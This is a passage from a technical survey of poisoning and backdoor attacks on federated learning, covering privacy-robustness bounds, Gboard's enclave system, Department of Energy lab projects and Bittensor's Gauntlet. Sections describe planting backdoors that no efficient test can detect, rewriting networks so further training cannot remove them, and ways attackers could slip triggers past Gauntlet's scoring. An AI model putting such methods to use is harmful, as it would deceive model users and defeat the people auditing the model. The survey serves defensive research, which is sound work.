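Allouah and colleagues derive the privacy term from the known result that a private procedure for averaging a single dataset has an error of at least about $d/(\varepsilon^2 m^2)$. They give all $n$ clients the same dataset, so the server can query it $n$ times, which weakens its privacy from $\varepsilon$ to about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. Replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ in the known bound gives $d/(\varepsilon^2 n m^2)$.

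The proof for the middle term uses one parameter. One client holds the dataset to be averaged, $f$ clients hold only the value −1, and the rest hold only +1. The algorithm has no information about which clients are honest, so it must be accurate for every possible honest group. The output of such an algorithm can also be used to estimate the one client's average, with an error only about $n/f$ times as large as the algorithm's own. The error of that estimate is known to be at least about $1/(\varepsilon^2 m^2)$, so the algorithm's own error must be at least $f/n$ times that.

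The theorem formally covers only very strict privacy. With 1,000 clients and 1,000 examples each, $\varepsilon$ has to be below about 0.002. Allouah and colleagues write that a different proof technique would remove this condition but give a somewhat weaker bound.

The middle term is $f/d$ times the privacy term. With a million parameters and 100 malicious clients, that ratio is one ten-thousandth, so robustness need add very little to the error that privacy already causes. But the method that achieves this uses SMEA, an aggregation rule that examines every possible group of $n-f$ clients and averages the group whose updates vary least in their most variable direction. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, it must compare about 17 trillion groups. The coordinate-wise and geometric medians are much faster, but their known guarantee multiplies the middle term by $d$, which makes it $f$ times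 the privacy term. The actual error may be smaller than this guarantee suggests.

At realistic scales, the privacy term matters most when clients hold few examples. With a million parameters, 1,000 clients and $\varepsilon = 1$, the term is about 0.001 if each client has 1,000 examples and 10 if each has ten. The examples in the proof have length 1, so an error of 10 would make the result useless. The constants could change these figures considerably, but a group of hospitals is clearly better placed than a network of phones. Hiding a client's whole dataset, rather than one example in it, would require even more noise.

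### Adding the noise after the comparison

The conflict between privacy and robustness depends on who adds the noise. According to work that Allouah and colleagues cite, the two reinforce each other if a trusted server sees the data and only the finished model needs protection. Multi-party computation can approximate such a server by applying a robust rule to the hidden updates and adding noise only to the result.

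*Giskard* (2026) describes a system of this kind. In a test on handwritten characters with 11,850 participants, 24 per cent of them malicious, it kept substantially more accuracy under four attacks than two robust rules applied to already noisy updates, at the same level of privacy. The test simulated the noise on unencrypted updates, so it measures the statistical benefit but not the overhead of the cryptography. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) calculates the noise that the trimmed mean needs to protect a client's whole dataset. The noise variance grows with the malicious share but falls as $1/n^2$ with the number of clients $n$, so doubling the number of clients halves the standard deviation.

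Clients can also reduce the noise without multi-party computation if each pair shares a random seed. In CafCor, the method in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025), each pair uses its seed to generate noise that cancels in the sum, like the masks in secure aggregation. Unlike the masks, this noise is limited in size, so the server can still roughly compare the updates. Each client also adds independent noise that doesn't cancel.

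Suppose the inputs are again 5, 7 and 9, and the shared noise is 3 for clients 1 and 2, −2 for clients 1 and 3, and 4 for clients 2 and 3. Without the independent noise, the clients send 6, 8 and 7, which still add up to 21. But if a robust rule rejects client 3, the remaining 6 and 8 add up to 14 instead of 12, because the noise clients 1 and 2 share with client 3 no longer cancels. Robustness therefore still reduces accuracy somewhat. Malicious clients also know the noise they share with others, so it doesn't protect anyone from them. If they obtain honest clients' seeds as well, they can bypass the privacy guarantee altogether, as *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) points out. Its main finding is that when some clients are malicious, stronger privacy doesn't consistently improve or worsen performance on new data.

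None of these methods reduces the $G^2$ term, since an attacker that imitates an unusual client doesn't need noise to hide in.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a more powerful attacker, a company that trains the whole model for a customer. They show two ways to plant a backdoor that lets the company change the model's answer to any input by slightly altering it.

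One method of planting a backdoor uses digital signatures and works for any classifier. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The company adds a signature check to the model, which treats part of each input as a message and another part, such as the last digits of a loan amount, as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves like the original. Provided that secure signatures exist, no efficient procedure can find any input on which the two models differ without the secret key. Cross-client validation would therefore miss this backdoor however much data the validators had. Someone who reads the model's parameters may still notice the signature check.

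The other method also defeats an inspector who has all the parameters, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It applies to a network with one hidden layer of random features,

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

An honest trainer draws $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and learns only the weights $w_i$. The malicious trainer draws $g_i$ and $b_i$ from a distribution with a hidden pattern. When it adds a secret vector to an input, every angle shifts by about half a turn, which changes the sign of every cosine and therefore of the answer. Telling this distribution from the honest one is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that new encryption standards also rely on. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can find the secret vector by subtracting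 one from the other.

These results rule out any efficient test of the finished model alone, including the statistical detectors that find many ordinary backdoors. They leave open checks on the training itself. The trainer could prove that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data, with random numbers that the customer supplied or several parties generated together. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes much more work than the training.

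Further training may not remove a backdoor. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows how to rewrite any network so that its gradient is zero for every measure of error, so gradient descent never changes it, though a customer might find the zero gradient suspicious. Averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input removes backdoors that need only small changes to the input, but an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can design a backdoor that needs larger changes.

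The proofs don't show that an ordinary client can plant such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, and *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) claims to prove that any effective poisoning of a dataset can be detected. In federated learning, the most obvious attacker would be the server, because it chooses the model's initial parameters. A client that replaces the whole model in one round has similar power, at least until honest clients train the model further. It is an open question whether a client could plant such a backdoor through updates within a norm bound.

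*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended inspection-proof backdoors to deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the other layers must not shrink or stretch differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. Adding a secret vector to any input then produces a very different input with almost the same output, which could cause a false match in a recognition system. If the first layer compresses $n$ numbers to $m$, even a test with unlimited computing power can distinguish the backdoored network from one without a backdoor with an advantage of only about $\sqrt{m/n}$. The backdoor's strength grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$.

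Bogdanov and colleagues also report that someone without the secret to the 2022 random-feature backdoor can efficiently find input changes that work better than the backdoor itself. Other researchers have designed undetectable backdoors for language models, but these need a form of program obfuscation that is far too slow to use. The signature method is already practical against customers who can only query a model, but the strongest proofs for customers who can inspect it still apply only to specially designed networks.

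### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to get correct answers from a backdoored model without finding the backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, start with a program that adds numbers modulo 100 but gets some sums wrong. Suppose an attacker has corrupted its answer to 23 + 58. The user picks a random number, say 40, and asks for 23 + 40 and 58 − 40. The program returns 63 and 18. The user then asks for 63 + 18 and gets 81, the right answer, without asking for 23 + 58. Some of these answers may also be wrong, so the user can repeat the procedure with other random numbers and take the most common result.

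The same idea works for a model whose correct answers lie close to a linear function. To get a trustworthy answer for an input $x^*$, the user picks two other inputs on a straight line with $x^*$, each of which is a random input on its own. The user extrapolates from the model's answers at these two inputs to $x^*$, repeats this several times and takes the median. The model must be accurate on most random inputs, which the user can check beforehand with a small test. Averaging over nearby inputs would be less safe, because an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of $x^*$.

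Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for functions with a few dominant patterns, such as shallow decision trees. They make assumptions about the true relationship between inputs and answers and about the distribution of inputs, but no security assumption about the model. In the basic linear method, errors can grow in proportion to the number of input dimensions, which would be a serious problem for photographs. Nobody has shown that image or language tasks have the required structure, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

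*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a different version of the problem, in which the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending against the backdoor is exactly as hard as learning the task. With limited computing power, defence is easier than learning for some kinds of model, but impossible for those flexible enough to contain obfuscated programs.

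## How the defences fare in deployed systems

A malicious participant's influence depends largely on how many others contribute to the same round. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes keyboard models that Google trained with 6,500 phones per round, so each phone had about 0.015 per cent of the weight. In a recent project that trained a language model over the internet, each of about 17 volunteers had about 6 per cent. In a group of four laboratories, each has 25 per cent. Operators also differ in what they can see. Google can't read what a single phone sends, the laboratories know who takes part, and everyone in the volunteers' network can see their updates.

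### How many phones an attacker can control

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), two of whose four authors worked at Google, argued that research on poisoning had assumed far too many attackers. Well-known attacks assumed that up to 25 per cent of clients were malicious, which would mean 250 million phones for Google's keyboard, with its roughly one billion installations. The paper considered 0.1 per cent a realistic maximum for attackers who only alter the data on a phone, and 0.01 per cent for those who break into the training software to send crafted updates. It based these percentages on surveys and on discussions among specialists, not on counts of compromised phones.

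Even 0.01 per cent of a billion phones is 100,000. These would cost $2.5 million at the price Shejwalkar and colleagues give of $25 each, and the attacker would also have to pay engineers to keep the malicious code working and undetected. The researchers argue that a group with that much access would make more money from stolen passwords or advertising fraud. This argument is convincing if the attackers are criminals, but less so if they work for a government that wants to influence what a keyboard suggests.

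The attacker's share also depends on the model. Google trains separate models for different languages. Daly and colleagues counted 35.5 million devices available for a Japanese one. An attacker who set all 100,000 phones to Japanese would control about 0.28 per cent of them, 28 times the assumed maximum. In a language with 900,000 other users, the same phones would make up 10 per cent.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, which lower accuracy on all inputs. They simulated 34,000 clients for FEMNIST, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for Purchase, a set of shopping records, and selected 25 or 50 clients per round. With plain averaging, the models reached these accuracies:

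| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

A later part of the paper gives different losses for FEMNIST, about five points from data poisoning and two from model poisoning.

The last column makes plain averaging look safer than it is, because it shows the best accuracy the model reached in any round. On FEMNIST, 0.01 per cent means three or four malicious clients among 34,000. With 50 clients per round, the server picks one of them about once in 200 rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the model learns nothing more once this happens, since the attacker can multiply its update by a number as large as $10^{20}$. The figures therefore probably show how far training had got by then. With 6,500 clients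 per round, the chance that a round includes at least one attacker is

$$1 - 0.9999^{6500} \approx 48\%,$$

so plain averaging without a limit would fail almost at once.

The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With 1 per cent of clients malicious, a norm limit, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean each kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point in most settings. In a longer test, with 5,000 rounds and 0.1 per cent of clients malicious, accuracy fell by less than five points under the norm limit and did not fall under the other two rules. Capping the number of examples per client was enough to stop data poisoning.

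Shejwalkar and colleagues also measured how much accuracy each rule loses when nobody attacks, using CIFAR-10 with data that varied between clients:

| Rule | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|
| Plain average, norm limit or trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | 81.1% |
| Voting among models trained by separate groups | 74.2% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

An operator that expects few attackers has little reason to accept the losses in the lower half of this table. The norm limit also takes much less computation than comparing every pair of updates. For 6,500 updates with ten million parameters each, a server would need about 200 trillion multiplications per round to compare every pair, but only 65 billion to measure the updates' lengths. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, production systems in 2021, including those of Google and Apple, used plain averaging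 as their only aggregation rule.

None of this covers backdoors. In an appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues concede that a client can plant one just by swapping labels, even against the best defences of the time. They cite *Attack of the Tails* (2020), which targeted inputs unlike the ordinary training data. Lycklama and colleagues found the same weakness in norm bounds with their European sevens, but their attacker took part in every round, as one of 30 clients. If only 0.1 per cent of clients are malicious, about 3 per cent of such rounds would include one, and honest clients would have much longer to undo each malicious update.

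In the later tests of SLVR, norm limits failed against an untargeted attack by 10 per cent of clients. This result contradicts the claim by Shejwalkar and colleagues that norm limits do as well as more complicated rules even at that share, but it does not contradict their conclusion about much smaller groups of attackers.

### Google's move to enclaves

In 2023, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, described how Google's keyboard combined federated learning with secure aggregation and differential privacy. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones no longer compute updates. They send encrypted training examples, and a program in Google's enclaves trains the model:

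1. A key service, which also runs in enclaves, gives the phone a public encryption key. The phone checks that the service's software appears in a public log.
2. The phone encrypts its examples and ties them to an access policy. The policy contains the training program and the fingerprints of the software that may run it, and it must also appear in the log.
3. The service gives the decryption key only to an enclave that matches the policy.
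4. The enclave trains the model with added noise and releases only the results that the program allows.

Daly and colleagues compared an English model trained this way with the one already in use. They measured privacy loss as a number $\rho$, which is smaller for stronger privacy and which a standard formula converts to the $\varepsilon$ of differential privacy:

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

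The new model had a $\rho$ of 0.215 and the old one 0.641. With $\delta = 0.00001$, this lowers $\varepsilon$ from about 6.1 to 3.4. Training took three weeks instead of two months. In a trial with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new model had no clear effect on how fast people typed or how often they changed the keyboard's suggestions.

The main gain against poisoning is that the enclave computes all the updates itself, so a phone can no longer send a crafted one. An attacker can still send false examples, including text that nobody typed. Meta's Papaya system uses enclaves only to combine updates that devices have computed, so its enclaves don't prevent model poisoning.

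The new system also makes it harder for attackers to take part more often than other people. In the old system, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available devices contributed to the Japanese model, and the server was more likely to pick devices that were available often or at unpopular times. An attacker who kept 3,550 phones constantly charging and connected to Wi-Fi would have had 0.01 per cent of the available devices. If the server picked all of them, they would have made up about 0.04 per cent of contributors. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), which presented an earlier enclave design, predicted that this bias would remain because phones still had to be online during training. The 2026 system collects the data before training. It received 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used each equally often. The same 3,550 phones would account for 0.02 per cent of the uploads.

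Differential privacy limits how much any one phone can change the model, including a malicious one. But if the privacy loss for one phone is $\rho$, the bound for a group of $k$ phones grows to $k^2\rho$. For ten phones the bound is 21.5, which is too high to guarantee anything useful, so differential privacy does not protect against 100,000 malicious phones.

The enclave's program could also run any of the checks for pooled data. Attackers could read the check in the public log and prepare for it. However, the system lets an operator load private code that processes each user's data separately, so a filter that works this way could keep its details secret. Nobody could read the rejected examples to see whether they came from an attacker or from someone who writes unusually. Daly and colleagues report no such filter and no test against poisoning.

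So far Google has trained models with up to ten million parameters this way, using as few as 14 machines. Daly and colleagues report that Apple's federated system has contributed to personalised speech recognition in Siri and to the QuickType keyboard, but they do not say how it handles malicious devices.

### Laboratories, hospitals and banks

Secure aggregation protects members of a small consortium less well than phone users, because far fewer participants need to collude to expose another's update. Among three hospitals, two can recover the third's update by subtracting their own from the sum. Even without collusion, the sum may reveal whose data it contains. If only one hospital treats a certain rare cancer, the others know that any pattern related to that cancer came from it.

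Noise is also much more damaging in a small group. In the earlier example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the noise in each parameter of the sum had a standard deviation of 19.4 for updates of length 1. Averaging over 6,500 phones reduces this to 0.003, but averaging over three hospitals only reduces it to 6.5, far more than any real signal. A hospital can use less noise if it protects only individual patients, but the other members may still learn about the hospital as a whole.

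When the members of a federation are organisations, they know one another, sign contracts and keep records. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore considered model poisoning impractical there. An outside attacker would have to break into a professionally run network and stay there, and a dishonest member would risk a lawsuit or prosecution. They tested data poisoning with 50 organisations, in which a small share of the customers or patients supplied false data. Plain averaging withstood it whether the malicious people were spread across all the organisations or concentrated in a few. They did not test their claim about model poisoning, and an insider at one of three hospitals would control a third of the average.

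*From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson et al., 2026) describes two projects at US Department of Energy laboratories. In one, three nuclear-weapons laboratories continued training Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters on scientific papers, and later used the same system on proprietary data that they could not pool. In the other, four supercomputers at three laboratories fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on chemistry tasks. Over eight rounds, the shared model's test loss fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and the model outperformed every model trained at a single site.

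The fine-tuning project used standard federated averaging, with no rule to limit or reject a harmful update. Kotevska and colleagues recommend safeguards including checking participants' identities, signing software so that each site can decide whose code to run, and reviewing a model for leaks before release. They list secure aggregation, differential privacy and enclaves as further tools. These measures help against outsiders, unsafe software and leaks, but an approved site could still send a poisoned model.

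Adding a robust aggregation rule would be difficult because the four sites held different kinds of data, such as reaction chemistry at one and chemical property prediction at another, so honest sites may look like outliers. If one of the four sites is malicious, the lower bound of Allouah and colleagues rules out any guarantee once $B^2$, the rate at which honest gradients can diverge, reaches 2. A backdoor in reaction chemistry would also last longer because no other site has data that would correct it.

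A small consortium can more easily investigate suspected poisoning after training. If the server keeps every site's model from every round, an auditor can compare the models or repeat the training without a suspect. With four sites, leaving out each one in turn takes only four extra runs. If the consortium hides updates from the server, members can publish commitments to their updates and agree to open them in a dispute. Intel's OpenFL software instead tries to prevent poisoning. According to Daly and colleagues, its members train inside enclaves, and the server's enclave checks which code produced an update before using it. This stops members from submitting crafted updates, but they can still train on false data.

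Banks use federated learning mainly to detect fraud. RAND's *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here's a Multilateral Alternative* (2026) gives the example of Taiwan's Fubon Financial Holdings, whose model reportedly detected fraud with an 80 per cent success rate and stopped NT$360 million from reaching criminals. Poisoning is a particular concern here because a criminal who could teach the model to ignore one type of transfer would profit directly. RAND does not discuss how the participants guard against poisoning.

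In fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, so a site might not need much poison to backdoor a language model. Those tests used pooled data, however. In the chemistry project, three of the four sites would train their models without poisoned data, and averaging might weaken the backdoor before it took hold. But the malicious site could try again to implant it in each round. Kotevska and colleagues report no attack on their models, simulated or real, so their results can't show which effect would be stronger.

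### Training a language model with strangers

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in tokens, has hosted several projects that anyone with suitable hardware can join. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bittensor's early competitions paid only for the best model, which encouraged participants to hoard their models.

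In a later system called Gauntlet, participants train one shared model, and the network pays them according to how useful their updates are. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. All participants, known as peers, put their updates in online storage that everyone in the network can read. A validator, a participant that scores the others, applies a reduced version of a peer's update to the model and measures how much the loss falls on some text $D$:

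$$\text{LossScore}_p(D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta \Delta_p, D).$$

Here $\theta$ is the current model, $\Delta_p$ is the update and $\beta$ sets how much of it the validator applies. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. A harmful update raises the loss, so it gets a negative score. Scores vary a lot between rounds, so the validator uses them only to rank peers and keeps a running rating of each, much like a chess rating.

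Because the updates are visible to everyone, a peer could copy someone else's instead of training, or register several accounts and upload the same update from each. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns different text to every peer in each round. The validator calculates the loss score on the peer's assigned text and on random text from the rest of the dataset, then updates a second rating:

$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma \mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{assigned}}) - \text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{random}})\big).$$

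The factor $\gamma$ determines how slowly old results fade. A peer that trained on its assigned text should usually improve the model more on that text than on random text. If it does so in 80 per cent of tests, $\mu_p$ settles near 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copier does so only about half the time, so its $\mu_p$ stays near zero. The final score is the product of the two ratings, so the copier earns little even if the update it copied was excellent. A copier that adds a little training on its own assigned text might still pass.

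The validator also runs quick checks for late or malformed updates and for peers whose model has drifted from the shared one. Each failure multiplies $\mu_p$ by 0.75, so eight failures cut it to a tenth of its original value. Payments grow with the square of the normalised score to discourage people from splitting their hardware among many accounts. If scores were proportional to computing power, one account with ten processors would earn 100 units, while ten accounts with one processor each would earn ten units in total.

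In each of the 20,000 rounds of the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the 15 highest-scoring peers contributed with equal weight. The system scaled their updates to the same length and added them up, then moved each parameter one fixed step up or down according to the sign of the total. Very large updates therefore have no extra influence. But if 14 honest peers' values for a parameter add up to 0.02 and the attacker sends −0.03, the parameter moves a full step in the wrong direction. An attacker has the most influence where honest peers contribute little or cancel one another out, as they may on rare subjects.

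The finished model did about as well on three standard tests as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Lidin and colleagues observed that scaling the updates significantly reduced the impact of misbehaving peers, but they do not say how many peers misbehaved or how many meant harm. They warn that Gauntlet may fail to detect some malicious behaviour, and that a bad update can do damage before the peer's score falls. Validators tested only five peers per round, so at least ten of the 15 contributions entered the model without a loss test in that round.

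Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 peers took part over the whole run, each with at least eight high-end graphics processors. The validator gave a peer a negative score if its update helped more on random text than on its assigned text, and the system scaled updates relative to their median length. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and 16.9 of them contributed to the model. Lidin and colleagues filtered out some submissions because they seemed low-quality or copied, but the system also kept spare peers on purpose and accepted at most 20 per round, so the gap between the two averages is not a count of cheats.

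The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 per cent for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, though it did somewhat worse on several tests of common sense. Open participation therefore didn't prevent useful training, but neither project's benchmarks would reveal a backdoor.

The loss test has the same limitation. An attacker can train honestly on its assigned text, add documents that contain a trigger, and get good scores on both kinds of text. Gauntlet deliberately lets peers use additional data and their own training settings, because this may produce better updates. A rule that every update must come from the assigned text alone would exclude these improvements along with the poison. The attacker would also be paid, which would help fund the attack. It would have about 6 per cent of the weight in every round it joined, and more if it ran several well-equipped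 accounts. Even 6 per cent is far more than Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for phones.

Other projects accept only approved contributors. One example is INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model trained over the internet on up to 14 machines. Approval makes fake accounts harder to use but gives up the open participation that Gauntlet was built to provide.

### The cost of hiding such large updates

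Gauntlet's peers train on public web text, so they have little reason to hide their updates. If volunteers trained on private messages, they would need secure aggregation, which would undo much of the compression that makes training over the internet possible. In Covenant-72B, a peer sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position, so each update takes about 2 gigabytes. Secure aggregation adds a mask that turns every unsent zero into a random number, so a peer would have to send all 72 billion values. At one byte each, they would take up 72 gigabytes, 36 times as much. Peers could agree in advance on which positions to send, but then each peer would no longer be sending its largest values.

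The time needed for proofs is another obstacle. ACORN's proofs take up to 80 seconds for 250,000 parameters, so a proof for 72 billion would take about nine months if the time grew in proportion to the model. Faster machines would shorten this, but a round in Covenant-72B allowed only 20 minutes for training. Kotevska and colleagues expect very large consortium models to exchange adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters, instead of the full model. An adapter with four million parameters would still be about 250 times as large as the updates used to test Armadillo.

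In *Aion*, Liu and colleagues avoid such proofs by limiting the size of each client's mask to a set fraction of the model's values, so the aggregators can check the length of the masked update directly. The researchers report that this completely resisted the poisoning attacks they tried, even with a poisoning rate of 50 per cent. However, a small mask reveals a lot about the update. If a value arrives as 5.6 and masks lie between 0 and 1, the aggregators know that the original was between 4.6 and 5.6. Like other norm bounds, the check is also weak against backdoors.

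### What a lack of reported attacks can show

None of the papers on these deployments describes a successful poisoning of a model in use. The closest cases are misbehaving peers and suspected copying on Bittensor. Copying is a way to get paid without doing the work, and does not necessarily harm the model.

The lack of reported attacks would be reassuring if operators were likely to notice one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model contains a backdoor. A lack of reports lowers this estimate to about 1 per cent if the operator would detect and report 90 per cent of backdoors, but only to about 9.5 per cent if the operator would detect and report 5 per cent of them.

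Operators probably have a low chance of detecting poisoning in models trained on phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that even an untargeted attack can go unnoticed, because an operator whose model reaches 80 per cent accuracy may not know that it could have reached 85. In its trial, Google measured typing speed and corrections over millions of devices, and a backdoor that produced a bad suggestion after one rare phrase would hardly change either number.

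Privacy measures such as secure aggregation also remove the evidence that an investigator would need. In Google's new system, the decryption keys expire (after 30 days in one example from Daly and colleagues), and nobody can then examine the training data, even inside an enclave. On Bittensor, the updates are visible and carry reliable timestamps, so an investigator who suspected a backdoor could trace it to an account if someone had kept copies of the updates. A consortium can do the same if it stores its members' updates.

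Operators could test their defences without waiting for an attack. Google, for example, could use some of its own phones to try to teach a trial model a harmless habit, such as completing a made-up phrase with a made-up word, and then check whether the model had learned it. It could vary the number of phones to measure how many an attacker would need.
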